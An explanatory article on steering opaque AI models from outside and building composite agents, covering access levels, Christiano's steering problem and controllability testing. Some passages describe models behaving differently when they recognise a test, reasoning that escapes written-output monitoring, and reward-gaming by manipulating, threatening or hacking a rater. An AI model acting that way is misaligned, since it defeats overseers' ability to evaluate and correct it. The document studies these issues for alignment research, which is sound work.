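# Controlling opaque machine learning models from outside and combining them into one agent

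## Opaque models, outside control and agents made of parts

A machine learning model is a mathematical function whose behaviour comes mostly from data. Its builders choose the function's general form and leave its weights, often billions of numbers, to be set by training. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the function's outputs score well on a large body of examples, and nobody records what any particular weight is for. A language model takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building a reply one token at a time.

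Many products now combine several models. An AI agent, a system that takes actions such as sending messages or spending money to complete a task, may contain one model that plans and another that writes, with ordinary software passing information between them. Engineers can explain the ordinary software line by line, but each model is an opaque component, meaning that its builders cannot explain its inner workings well enough to predict what it will do. How precisely can an outside program control such a model, and how can models trained separately act together as one agent?

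Both questions bear on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. The obvious way to build a trustworthy agent is to train a model that shares its users' goals, but no one can yet reliably confirm that training has produced such a model. If outside programs can steer opaque parts, or firmly limit what those parts do, a useful agent might not need parts that share its users' goals.

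### Two senses of "opaque"

A model can be opaque because outsiders have no access to its internals. The strongest commercial models run on their providers' own computers, and a customer sends in text and gets text back. A model can also be opaque because people don't understand its internals even when they can see them. Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model and look at every number in it, but the review *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) points out that these networks are so complicated that the internal information is hard to use. A company can give outsiders access by publishing a model's weights, but this doesn't make the model easier to understand, and the company's own staff have the same difficulty as everyone else.

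As a network processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, that carry the intermediate results. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic trained two copies of a language model together to make activations readable. One copy describes an activation in words, the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and the training rewards an accurate rebuild. The descriptions read as plausible interpretations, and in an audit of the model Claude Opus 4.6 they exposed cases where the model registered that it was being evaluated but did not write this in its output. The training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their case studies with independent methods. The descriptions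 are useful, but they do not fully explain how the network arrives at its answer.

A complete account of how neural networks work has proved hard to get. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team historically aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by splitting them into interpretable components. Over the past year, it has shifted substantially towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A Google DeepMind team had made a similar shift a year earlier. Its paper *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) says that goals like near-complete reverse-engineering "still feel far out of reach". One reason it gives is self-repair, which happens when researchers disable part of a network to find out what it did and other parts compensate, muddying the result. Another is that modern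 agents work through long runs of sampled text and calls to outside tools, which makes their behaviour much more complex to explain.

Nick Cammarata is more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay of October 2026 from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence of tangled networks. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs and only 2–4% remain unexplained, though the exact share depends on what counts as a single job. The pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026), in the forum reply *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, adds that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether the techniques carry over to models with unpublished designs. If they do, this kind of opacity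 may shrink faster than the two larger teams expect. Researchers who knew what each neuron responds to would still have to work out what the whole model will do with an unfamiliar request.

### What an outsider can read and set

Black-box access means being able to give a model inputs and read its outputs, without seeing or changing its internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes it as typical of most current third-party evaluations. Some arrangements allow more, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into black-box, grey-box and white-box levels. Someone building an agent mainly needs to know which control inputs each level supplies. A control input is anything the outside program can set to change what the model does.

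| Access to | What an outsider can read | What an outsider can set |
|---|---|---|
| Text in and out | The reply, and sometimes the written reasoning before it | The prompt, with any examples or documents in it |
| Output probabilities | The score of each candidate token | The rule for picking tokens, if the provider exposes it |
| Activations | The intermediate numbers in each layer | With write access, the activations themselves, for instance by adding a vector |
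| Weights | The whole model, with the gradients that guide training | The weights, through further training towards any objective |

Changing the rule for picking tokens changes the output without changing the model. The network gives each candidate token *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ, and the usual rule picks each token with probability proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. With two candidates scoring 2 and 1, the rule picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at *T* = 1 and 88% of the time at *T* = 0.5. An outsider who can lower the temperature can make replies more uniform, but not more correct.

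A customer can sometimes change a model's weights without being able to read them. Charnock and colleagues place fine-tuning (further training on the customer's own examples) at the grey-box level because a provider can offer it as a remote service, keeping the weights hidden from the customer. Different groups of writers also use the access labels differently, so an engineer learns fairly little from the term "grey-box" alone. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) use it for an investigator who has the logs, prompts and records of tool use around a model but nothing from inside it.

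The provider of a closed model can also remove a control. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, documents that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature and two related settings that earlier versions accepted. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message stating that output probabilities are unavailable for the company's reasoning models. Charnock and colleagues note that an outsider can analyse these probabilities to work out a model's size and architecture, so a provider may have a security reason to withhold them. An agent that depends on such a control may stop working as designed when the provider releases a new version.

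Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor a model by reading what it writes may learn less than they used to.

### Four meanings of control

Saying that someone can "control" a model may mean at least four things, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence of another. For example, a language model might write to hotels for a traveller, and its operator might want every message to ask for a room at no more than €150 a night.

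The weakest claim is that the wanted message is reachable, meaning that some input produces it. In control theory, the reachable set is everything that the allowed inputs can produce from a given starting state. An operator can usually get the message by typing all of it into the prompt and telling the model to copy it, but then she has to write it herself. Reachability doesn't guarantee that a plain request will work reliably. A model that copies a finished message perfectly might include the limit only seven times in ten when told to "stay under €150".

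Even if the plain request worked in all of ten thousand trials, that would not rule out a message accepting a room at €900. A hotel's reply might contain the sentence "your client has already agreed to €900", which appeared in none of the trials. The operator cannot test every input, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ inputs that are just twenty tokens long. Charnock and colleagues write that sampling cannot efficiently cover the space of inputs, and that black-box methods have proved unreliable at detecting jailbreaks (inputs that defeat a model's safety training) and backdoors (hidden triggers planted in the model).

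An outside program can sometimes prevent outputs that the model itself does not rule out. For example, a few lines of code could block any outgoing message that contains a number above 150 written in digits. This can work even if the model is unreliable and keeps writing useless letters. But the filter would miss "nine hundred euros" because the amount is spelled out in words.

The most ambitious claim is that the model's own aims are good, meaning that its behaviour tends towards the traveller's interests in situations nobody specified. Good aims would not guarantee that the other claims hold, since a well-meaning model can still misread a price. Good behaviour on request is also poor evidence of good aims. Google DeepMind's researchers report that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model had become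 much better at recognising tests. When an Anthropic team subtracted a vector associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

It is less clear how much the 8% reflects the model's aims, because an intervention of this kind can have side effects, and Google DeepMind's team considers it a core difficulty to tell these apart from the effects of the model's aims. The episode does show that a perfect test record does not establish that a model's aims are settled. It also shows that people can control a model from outside without fully understanding it. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the people who used it had a highly incomplete picture of what was happening inside the model.

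### A travel-booking agent

The imaginary letter-writing model could be part of a larger imaginary system. In this system, a planner turns the traveller's wishes into a list of bookings to make. A price predictor takes a hotel and a date and returns a forecast in euros. The letter-writing model turns items on the planner's list into messages. Ordinary code runs the three models in turn and stores the payment card details. This system is a composite agent, which means a system of several models and ordinary code that together choose actions.

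An interface is the form in which one component passes information to another. The predictor passes the planner a single number, and the planner passes the writer a list. Both interfaces carry little information. If the traveller has mentioned a bad knee and the planner's list has no place for it, the writer cannot include a request for a ground-floor room, however well it writes.

A contract is a stated guarantee about what a component will do with any input of an agreed kind. Conventional software has many contracts. A sorting routine, for example, returns the same numbers in ascending order for every list it receives, so a programmer can rely on it without reading its code. Trained models come with test scores instead, which describe only their performance on the inputs tested. In *The Steering Problem*, an essay abridged from a 2014 document, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano models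 cognitive abilities as boxes "with well-defined contracts" so that theoretical work can begin. He concedes that real AI research yields abilities with "no simple performance guarantees".

Coherence is the degree to which a composite agent's statements, plans and actions are consistent with one another and serve one goal. If the planner has changed the arrival to Wednesday while the writer is still negotiating with the hotel about Tuesday, coherence is low, even though the writer's messages are fluent and polite.

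Some failures come from one part of the agent. Suppose a festival moves from June to May, and the predictor, whose training data ends before the change, forecasts €90 for a May night that costs €240. The planner and the writer work correctly, but they use the wrong price. Comparing the predictor's forecasts with actual May prices is enough to find the fault, without examining the rest of the agent.

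Other failures arise only from how two parts interact. Suppose the predictor meets a good contract, under which its forecast for any hotel and night is right on average and its errors have a standard deviation of €15. The planner chooses the hotel with the lowest forecast, as its designers asked. If 200 hotels all charge €150, chance errors will typically put the lowest forecast about 2.75 standard deviations below the true price, near €109. The planner therefore budgets €109 for a room that costs €150, and it will underestimate the price on nearly every trip.

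Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Both components would pass separate tests, because the predictor's forecasts are unbiased and the planner does pick the lowest one. They fail together because the contract covers a hotel chosen without regard to its forecast, and the planner chooses by forecast. The engineers could fix this by changing the interface so that the predictor passes on a range along with its best guess, and by having the planner allow for having picked the lowest forecast.

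Finding such a fault after the event is harder, and the difficulty depends on how much access the investigator has. Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider a hypothetical financial assistant that begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product and finally triggers an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned training data, a corrupted entry in the documents it consults, malicious text in a prompt, a model update or a weak check on the payment tool. The firm that deployed the assistant can match logs against prompts and rerun the parts it controls, but it cannot inspect the model. The model's provider can test whether the behaviour traces back to the training data. An outside regulator who sees only inputs and outputs has to build a stand-in model and reason from that, so its conclusions are less certain.

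## Christiano's steering problem

Someone who sees only a model's inputs and outputs can't easily explain its failures, but may still be able to build something useful with it. In *The Steering Problem* (2014), Paul Christiano supposes that engineers have black-box access to models that predict, plan or answer questions as well as a capable human. He asks whether the engineers could use these models to write a program "as useful as a well-motivated human with those abilities".

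The steering problem is hard because nobody can say exactly what it means to be as useful as possible, so faster computers alone would not solve it. Prediction, by contrast, is defined precisely enough that researchers could already write a program to do it well if computing power were unlimited. Christiano worried about a world in which machines are good only at pursuing goals that people can define. For example, human-level components could probably run an autonomous corporation that maximises its own growth, since growth is easy to measure. The corporation might then campaign to change policy and pay people to protect it, and people might be unable to remove it even after it had stopped serving anyone.

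### Three ways to run a conference

Christiano's example is an AI that has to run an academic conference. The people in charge could try to write down exactly what makes a conference good. They might list attendance, cost and the quality of the papers, and forget that junior researchers come partly to meet senior ones. An AI that maximises the listed items would cut the coffee breaks to fit in more papers. Christiano thinks that the full requirements may be too complex and varied to write down.

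They could instead train the AI to imitate successful organisers, but it would never do better than them and would probably do worse. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano describes a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about 3 seconds, and knocks the pile over in the other 5%. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. If imitation is measured by how often the robot's behaviour matches the person's, the robot does best by failing every time, since failing matches 5% of the time and stacking slowly never does.

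The same thing could happen at the conference. A human organiser usually haggles with the caterers by phone and occasionally gives up and pays the asking price. An AI might be unable to haggle by phone but able to get the same discount by collecting written quotes. It would imitate her most closely by always paying the asking price. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) examines several arguments, including Christiano's, that advanced imitators of humans could threaten humanity's survival, and concludes that they are mistaken. Even if the paper is right, an imitator that poses no such threat can still organise a conference badly.

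The third option is to tell the AI to maximise people's satisfaction with the conference. Christiano objects that "we'll get what we measure". If the measure is a short questionnaire handed out at the closing dinner, the AI will do best by spending its money on the dinner. A thorough evaluation would be harder to game, but would make the event much more expensive. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes a more refined version, in which one model learns a reward function from the user's feedback and an agent learns to maximise that reward. The user doesn't have to write the measure down, but the learned reward can still leave out whatever the user failed to notice when giving feedback.

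### Hugh and the boxes

To make the question precise, Christiano imagines a particular person, Hugh, and gives the engineers black boxes that match Hugh's abilities. Each box comes with a contract.

| Box | What it does | When it counts as "Hugh-level" |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Takes a statement and returns a probability that it is true | Its judgements are never predictably worse than Hugh's |
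| Online learning | Takes a series of labelled examples and guesses the next label | After any series of examples, its guess is on average at least as good as Hugh's |
| Reinforcement learning | Acts in an environment and receives rewards | After any series of observations, its expected reward from then on is at least as high as Hugh's |
| Unlimited computation | Runs any algorithm in a single step | It matches Hugh at every task that someone can state precisely |

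The word "predictably" in the first contract allows the box to get a question wrong that Hugh would have got right. But the box would break the contract if people could tell in advance that it would do worse than Hugh on, say, questions about train timetables.

The contract for reinforcement learning also leaves room for error. A follow-up post, *Problem: safe AI from episodic RL*, divides the learner's work into episodes, each ending in a reward, and requires the learner's total reward to be almost as large as Hugh's. The permitted gap is called the regret. Suppose each reward is between 0 and 1 and the regret is 50. Over 10,000 episodes, the learner's average reward can fall at most 0.005 below Hugh's. But the learner could meet this requirement by matching Hugh in 9,950 episodes and scoring 0 in 50 where Hugh would have scored 1, and those 50 might include important tasks such as signing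 the venue contract.

Christiano considers a box with unlimited computation as an extreme case. He notes that even then it is not clear how to solve the steering problem, which suggests that the difficulty lies in stating the task.

The boxes supply Hugh's abilities without his motives. Christiano's simplest way to handle "well-motivated" is to require the program to work no matter which human Hugh is. If the boxes matched a lazy person's abilities, engineers would still have to produce a program as useful as a helpful person with the same abilities. The program must also improve as the boxes do, however capable Hugh becomes.

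To define "as useful as", let *H* be a box that simulates Hugh, or perhaps consults him remotely. A program *P* is as useful as Hugh for some purpose if anyone with a project that uses *H* for that purpose can efficiently turn it into a project that uses *P*. The new project must not take much more time, computation, human labour or other resources, or have significant extra side effects. For example, if a conference committee had planned to use one copy of *H* to choose papers and another to deal with the hotel, it should be able to replace both copies with *P* without redesigning everything.

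When Christiano reposted an abridged version of *The Steering Problem* in 2018, an anonymous reader asked why the definition covers every project, when *P* could accomplish the same purpose in its own way. Christiano replied that a way to use *P* doesn't help someone who can't find it. Under his definition, anyone who can find a way to do the job with *H* can also find a way to do it with *P*. Another reader, Chantiel, pointed out that a program might slightly improve the music someone loves, ruin the comedy they care about less, and still count as useful for the tasks they care about most. The ban on significant side effects seems to answer part of this objection, but somebody still has to decide which side effects are significant.

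### Choosing what an overseer would rate highest

If the boxes have no good motives to offer, the program has to get its good behaviour from somewhere else. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano gets it from a human overseer, again named Hugh. The easy case is a question-answering box that understands ordinary language. The agent, which he names Arthur, then works as follows:

1. Arthur lists the actions open to it.
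2. For each action *a*, it asks the box what rating Hugh would give *a*, on a scale from 0 to 1, if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide.
3. It uses the box's probabilities for the possible answers to calculate the expected rating of *a*.
4. It takes the action with the highest expected rating.

Suppose the main speaker cancels two weeks before the conference. Arthur might calculate an expected rating of 0.8 for inviting a respected local researcher, 0.5 for leaving a gap in the programme and 0.05 for keeping the original speaker's name on the posters, so it would send the invitation. The box could predict that Hugh would dislike misleading posters, so nobody had to write a rule against them.

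The real Hugh rarely has to rate anything. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano suggests that a system consult a person with a small probability, such as 0.001%, and otherwise act on its prediction of what the person would have told it. A system that makes a million decisions a day would need about ten ratings a day. If each rating took three hours, that would be about thirty hours of human work, compared with three million for rating every decision. The occasional real ratings also provide training data and give the box a definite event to predict.

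Christiano prefers ratings of actions to ratings of outcomes because they are much easier for the overseer to give. An overseer might need to become radically wiser to judge an entire future, but he can judge an action knowing only what the AI knows, according to *Abstract approval-direction*. Suppose a diamond is in one of two boxes and the AI's evidence makes the left one more likely. An overseer with the same evidence will approve of opening the left box, which is the best the AI could do with that evidence.

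Errors should also be milder. If Hugh rated actions carelessly, Arthur would work carelessly, and Hugh would probably notice. But an agent with a slightly wrong goal of its own would have a reason to hide the mistake from him.

The procedure limits Arthur to actions that look good to Hugh, so it would reject a brilliant chess move that Hugh would take for a blunder. Christiano hopes to loosen this limit by letting the hypothetical Hugh think for longer, use computers and assistants, and rate smaller steps, such as choosing which lines of play to explore next.

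### Where the procedure breaks

A sensible overseer can still cause a disaster by using the rating scale badly. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it expects Hugh to know whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh rates a safe crossing 1 and a collapse 0, he has to rate staying put above 0.99 to prevent this. Christiano would also have Hugh give crossing a high rating only if Arthur knows that the bridge is safe.

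Good ratings would make the procedure surprisingly strong. In *Safe AI from question-answering*, Christiano considers an AI, *A*, that makes only yes-or-no decisions and asks the box which option the user would choose after very long thought. For the proof, he assumes that the user picks at random, with the difference between the two probabilities equal to the difference in value between the two outcomes. He then compares *A* with a rival, *B*, over *n* decisions. Let *U*ₜ be the value of the outcome if *B* makes the first *t* decisions and *A* makes the rest. At decision *t*, *B*'s chance of giving the right answer exceeds *A*'s by *U*ₜ − *U*ₜ₋₁. When these differences are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving *U*ₙ − *U*₀, the value of *B*'s run minus the value of *A*'s. So if *B* gets better results, it must be better at answering the questions that come up along the way. If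 *B* got its answers by asking Hugh, better results would mean that the box had broken its contract.

The proof assumes that the user's long deliberation reflects what he values, and nobody can run that deliberation to check. The imagined user might, for example, become convinced that he is in a simulation and start behaving erratically. Engineers also cannot train the box on the questions that matter most, because they never see the right answers. The version with a few hours of thought is much easier to test, but the user may miss something he would have noticed with more time.

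Maximising a rating also tends to select actions that are rated too highly. According to *Challenges for safe AI from RL*, a bad answer could score highly by exploiting the rater's biases, threatening him with retaliation for a low score, or breaking into the computer that records the scores. Even without such manipulation, the optimizer's curse applies. When Arthur has thousands of actions to choose from, the box will often have overrated the one with the highest predicted rating.

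Christiano's main defence is to have other AIs warn Hugh about manipulation. This works only if pointing out a trick is easier than carrying it out, which he finds very plausible. He also considers a worst case in which the best plan, the process that produced it and the evidence of its safety are all incomprehensible to people. He thinks this unlikely but admits he has no compelling argument against it. Overall, he judged that none of the problems looked fatal, but that he "probably wouldn't want to bank on the proposal".

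### His later verdict

*The state of the steering problem* reviews Christiano's progress. He thought he had a reasonable candidate solution for the question-answering box, with the drawbacks just described. He also had a "promising but unsatisfying" solution for a very powerful predictor. Engineers could test it thoroughly and train the predictor directly on the predictions that matter, but it would not work with a weaker predictor.

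Christiano was least sure about reinforcement and supervised learners. In *Steps towards safe AI from online learning*, he proposed training such a learner to give answers that Hugh scores highly. While scoring, Hugh may put smaller questions to the same learner. The system sometimes picks one of those smaller answers for Hugh to score in the same way, and this repeats down to a fixed depth. Hugh can therefore judge an answer he could not have checked alone, provided each question is a little easier than the one above it. Christiano called this superficially plausible but had "little idea whether it would really work". This case matters most because almost any AI that performs well in the real world could also serve as a reinforcement learner, so a solution here would cover nearly every other kind of box.

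Overall, Christiano found the steering problem much easier than he had expected. But his proposals all assume that the learner's mistakes are very small, or come early, or that no small set of decisions is decisive. The fifty bad episodes in the earlier example would violate this assumption if they fell at the wrong moments. Failures could also be correlated, so that many AIs fail at once.

Christiano also worried that a component optimised for some intermediate purpose could behave in undesirable ways, even if the whole system solved the steering problem. A reinforcement learner might also decide at a key moment that it cared about something other than reward. He compared this to human evolution, which selected people for reproduction but produced many who choose to pursue other things. Arthur has a related weakness, because its box might pursue its own goals while predicting Hugh's ratings.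 Christiano suggested having the box choose its internal steps by Hugh's approval as well, but an engineer with only black-box access cannot arrange this.

### Objections

Real abilities may be nothing like boxes with contracts. Critics could argue that rich, messy abilities will be easier to use than idealised ones, so the problem may solve itself. Christiano answers that nobody can yet describe any ability, short of exactly reproducing human behaviour, that would make the problem easy. Critics could instead argue that messy abilities will be harder to use, so solutions for idealised ones will be worthless. He accepts that many such solutions will not apply, but expects some techniques to carry over, and suggests weakening the contracts gradually to find out which. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it gives an engineer little reason to trust any particular program built from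 real models.

Another objection is that people could keep making the decisions and use AI as a tool. Christiano thinks this is right while AI systems remain limited. He then imagines a million people overseeing a billion machines. Each person would watch a thousand machines, with about 29 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. With a trillion machines, each would get about 0.03 seconds. Some decisions are also too fast for human review, and some are too difficult, as if a physics undergraduate had to supervise a team of world-class physicists. Companies that dropped human review would tend to outcompete those that kept it.

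The AI researcher John Schulman describes a similar pressure in the talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*. He thinks it would already be useful for an assistant to ask permission before spending its user's money or giving a password to another site, but he expects people to want to drop the requirement because it slows things down. Once people have handed over enough work, they may struggle to take it back. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano compared a society that relies on misaligned machines to one with ten bad employees for every human.

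The objection about "scaling down" is more damaging, and Christiano raises it himself. "Human-level abilities" might mean high-level skills such as answering questions, or lower-level brain functions such as perception, intuition and motor control. It would be very hard to work out what a person wants by studying those functions, and a person given a task that doesn't serve their goals may pursue their own agenda. A program assembled from similar low-level parts could be just as unpredictable. Christiano suggests studying boxes that learn as well as a human who spends only 500 milliseconds on each example, but he offers no solution and leaves this as a "natural but challenging next step".

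### From using a model to training one

The 2018 repost was part of a series on iterated amplification, Christiano's plan for training AI systems with help from earlier ones. A reader, Rafael Harth, couldn't see the connection. He wrote that the steering problem is about what to do with abilities that already exist, while iterated amplification is about training a system from scratch. Ben Pace replied that the essay had helped him see why the research mattered, because it shows that "useful" is much harder to define than other tasks. He agreed that the later work relaxes the assumption of human-level ability. Rohin Shah noted that if the aim is to prevent catastrophe, someone must also argue either that weaker AI systems are unlikely to be very dangerous or that the solutions will work for them too.

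Harth's complaint seems fair. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano calls an AI aligned with its operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". This definition requires the AI itself to have good motives, while the 2014 question allowed the parts to have no motives at all. Christiano had seen early on that his question left something out, and when he announced *The Steering Problem*, he warned that people might introduce unwanted goals while building the abilities. Joe Carlsmith's more recent essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* focuses on this part of the problem and lists the opacity of AI cognition among the difficulties. It also mentions building more transparent agents out of opaque parts, an approach Eric Drexler has developed, so the 2014 idea remains one option among several.

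### Today's models as boxes

The same announcement called it "very improbable" that deep learning, the method behind today's language models, could produce human-level AI. Those models are now closest to Christiano's easy case. Users can ask them questions in ordinary language on almost any subject, for far less than it would cost to hire Hugh for a few hours. A programmer could turn Arthur's four steps into a working, if unreliable, conference organiser in an afternoon.

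Christiano's contract would guarantee that a model's judgements are never predictably worse than a given person's. No provider offers that guarantee, so the programmer would still have only test scores to rely on.

Today's models also have dispositions from their training. Christiano's box is supposed to report how Hugh would rate an action, but a language model trained to be agreeable might predict that Hugh will like whatever the prompt seems to favour, and one trained to be cautious might predict that he will disapprove of a sensible risk. Arthur would treat both predictions as facts about Hugh. The programmer could catch some of these errors by comparing predictions with the real Hugh's occasional ratings, but at ten ratings a day she would take a long time to find the rare ones.

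MONA, a training method from Google DeepMind, builds human approval into training. In an interview with AXRP (2025), David Lindner explains that the AI receives two rewards at each step, one for how well it did at the task and one that stands in for how sensible humans would find the action in the long term. The second reward resembles the rating that Arthur uses its box to predict. But MONA uses it to change the model's weights, which Christiano's engineers could not do, and they would still have to find out how a model trained this way behaves in situations its training did not cover.

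## Apple's tests of whether models can be driven to a requested output

Unlike Christiano's engineers, whose boxes came with contracts, engineers who use real models have to find out by trial what a model will do, and they need to know how many trials are enough. In *GenCtrl* (2026), Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, most of them at Apple, answer that question with control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to bring a system such as an aircraft to a desired state.

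*GenCtrl* argues that people who try to control a model usually assume that some input will produce the output they want, that this is true however the conversation began, and that the output follows the request (calibration). The paper tests the first two assumptions with a statistical guarantee and measures calibration separately.

### A conversation as a control system

A conversation begins with opening text, the starting state *x*₀. At each turn *t*, the user supplies a control input *u*ₜ, usually a prompt, and the model's reply becomes the new state. A readout *h* turns the reply into a measurement *y*ₜ, such as its length in characters or a formality score between 0 and 1. Black-box access is enough, because the tester only has to run the model and measure the results.

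If *U* is the collection of allowed inputs, the reachable set from *x*₀ after *t* turns is:

*R*(*x*₀, *U*, *t*) = {*y* : some inputs *u*₀, …, *u*ₜ₋₁ in *U* give *y*ₜ = *y*}

The controllable set contains the measurements that can be reached from every starting state. A single starting state could leave this set empty, so Cheng and colleagues define an α-controllable set, which includes a measurement even if a share α of starting states can't reach it. In their example, a conversation opens with "Hi", "Hello", "Hey" or nothing, and the user asks for a sentence of one to ten words. Suppose the model can produce sentences of 2, 3, 5 and 8 words, each from exactly three of the four openings. None of these lengths is in the controllable set, but all four are in the α-controllable set when α = 0.25.

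When the score is continuous, a model may have no reply that scores exactly 0.3333, because its vocabulary is finite. Cheng and colleagues therefore accept near misses within a tolerance γ, which amounts to dividing the scale into cells. A tolerance of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 gives ten cells.

### How many trials are enough

Take one starting state first. The tester divides the scale into *N* cells and agrees to ignore any cell that fewer than a share *p* of her randomly chosen inputs would hit. If a cell's share is at least *p*, then *m* independent trials all miss it with probability at most (1 − *p*)ᵐ. There are at most *N* such cells, so the chance of missing any of them is at most *N*(1 − *p*)ᵐ. Requiring this to be no more than δ gives the first bound:

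*m* ≥ max(*N*, log(δ/*N*) / log(1 − *p*))

The *N* inside the maximum is there because *m* trials cannot hit more than *m* cells.

The tester then repeats the exercise for *k* randomly chosen starting states and keeps only the cells that turned up for all of them. If fewer than 1 − α of starting states can reach a cell, it survives all *k* rounds with probability below (1 − α)ᵏ. She wants such false positives to make up less than ε of the result, except with probability δ_C. This gives the second bound:

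*k* ≥ log(εδ_C) / log(1 − α)

If δ_R is the error probability that she chose for each reachable set, her overall confidence is at least (1 − δ_C)(1 − δ_R)ᵏ.

Suppose she uses ten cells, *p* = 0.05, α = 0.1, ε = δ_C = 0.05 and δ_R = 0.0009. The second bound gives log(0.0025)/log(0.9) ≈ 56.9, so she needs 57 starting states. The first gives log(0.00009)/log(0.95) ≈ 181.6, so she needs 182 trials for each state. The total is 10,374 conversations, and her overall confidence is 0.95 × 0.9991⁵⁷, or about 90%. She has to make δ_R this small because each of the 57 starting states adds another chance of error. With δ_R = 0.05 she would need only 104 trials for each state, but her overall confidence would fall to about 5%.

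Cheng and colleagues used Gemma3-4B, a small open-weight model from Google, to check the first bound. They repeated the estimate 200 times, and the recommended 104 trials achieved the stated 95% confidence. About 40 trials would have been enough, so the bound was somewhat conservative in this case.

The theorem shows only that, probably, fewer than a share *p* of the sampled inputs would reach the region outside the estimated set. The tutorial *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes that region more strongly, as one that no allowed sequence of inputs can reach. Suppose the letter-writing model from the travel agent accepts a €900 room once in a thousand conversations. Over 10,374 conversations it would do so about ten times. The test would still leave "accepts €900" out of the controllable set, because the model would never have accepted the room from most starting states.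 An engineer worried about rare disasters should look at the individual conversations, which the procedure also returns, and choose a much smaller *p*.

A smaller *p* requires more trials. For a toxicity score with eight cells, *p* = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, Cheng and colleagues say that 2,204 trials are enough. Their formula gives 5,073 for a single starting state, and the lower figure seems to come from mixing base-10 and natural logarithms.

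The procedure can also miss controllable cells, because it keeps only those reached from every sampled starting state. If 95% of starting states can reach a cell, it belongs in the controllable set for α = 0.1. But all 57 sampled states would reach it only about 5% of the time, so the procedure would usually drop it. A verdict of "controllable" is therefore more trustworthy than a verdict of "not controllable". Cheng and colleagues write that their estimate has no false negatives, which seems to be a mistake. Amo Alonso and Pavone instead keep any cell that at least 1 − α of the sampled states reach. This fits the definition better, but they use the same formula for *k*, and its proof relies on the stricter rule.

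### Several properties at once

An operator usually cares about several properties at once, such as whether a letter is formal, short and easy to read. If each property has ten cells, two properties have 100 combinations and three have 1,000. The operator also has to lower *p*, because each of 1,000 equally likely combinations would have a share of 0.001, and a test with *p* = 0.05 would ignore them all. The table sets *p* at half the equal share and keeps the other settings from the worked example.

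| Properties | Cells (*N*) | *p* | Trials per starting state | Trials for 57 starting states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.05 | 182 | 10,374 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.005 | 2,318 | 132,126 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.0005 | 27,835 | 1,586,595 |

Cheng and colleagues point out that the real growth is usually slower, because it depends on the intrinsic dimension of the reachable set, roughly the number of properties that can vary independently. A letter's word count and character count rise together, so testing both needs few more cells than testing one. But they accept that the method scales badly when the properties are independent and the tester wants precision. They suggest using coarser cells, such as "safe" and "unsafe". Amo Alonso and Pavone name the joint testing of several correlated properties as the natural next step.

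### Formality and other small tasks

Cheng and colleagues asked three small language models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, to write a story with a requested level of formality. The number before the B is the approximate number of weights in billions. Another model, Mistral-7B, supplied the opening lines, and a neural network scored the formality of each reply. If a reply missed the requested level, the program sent the model the requested and actual scores, along with whether the reply was too formal or too informal, and let it try again. Each conversation lasted up to five turns.

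Without examples, none of the models covered the whole formality scale within five turns, and all three tended to produce formal text. Gemma3-4B's controllable set covered barely half the scale after five turns. Cheng and colleagues then added five short texts to the first prompt, each labelled with its formality. With these examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole scale by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B still did not. The five examples helped Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B more than five turns of feedback did, while SmolLM3-3B gained more from the feedback.

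One likely reason examples help is that the labelled texts show the scoring network's scale. Without them, a model has no information about what that network would rate as 25% formal. Some of the error that Cheng and colleagues measured may therefore come from a mismatch between the model's scale of formality and the network's, rather than from an inability to write as asked.

After feedback, the models often overshot the target instead of moving steadily closer to it. With Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, this was more visible when they had examples. In one of the Qwen3-4B conversations that went well, the program requested 25.65%. The model first wrote "wow i'm so tired of this weather", which scored 12.27%, and then "i'm really fed up with the rain today", which scored 25.24%. The first reply closely follows the 25% example in the prompt, "Wow I'm so tired." Cheng and colleagues noticed that the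 model usually took the nearest example and changed a word or two at a time.

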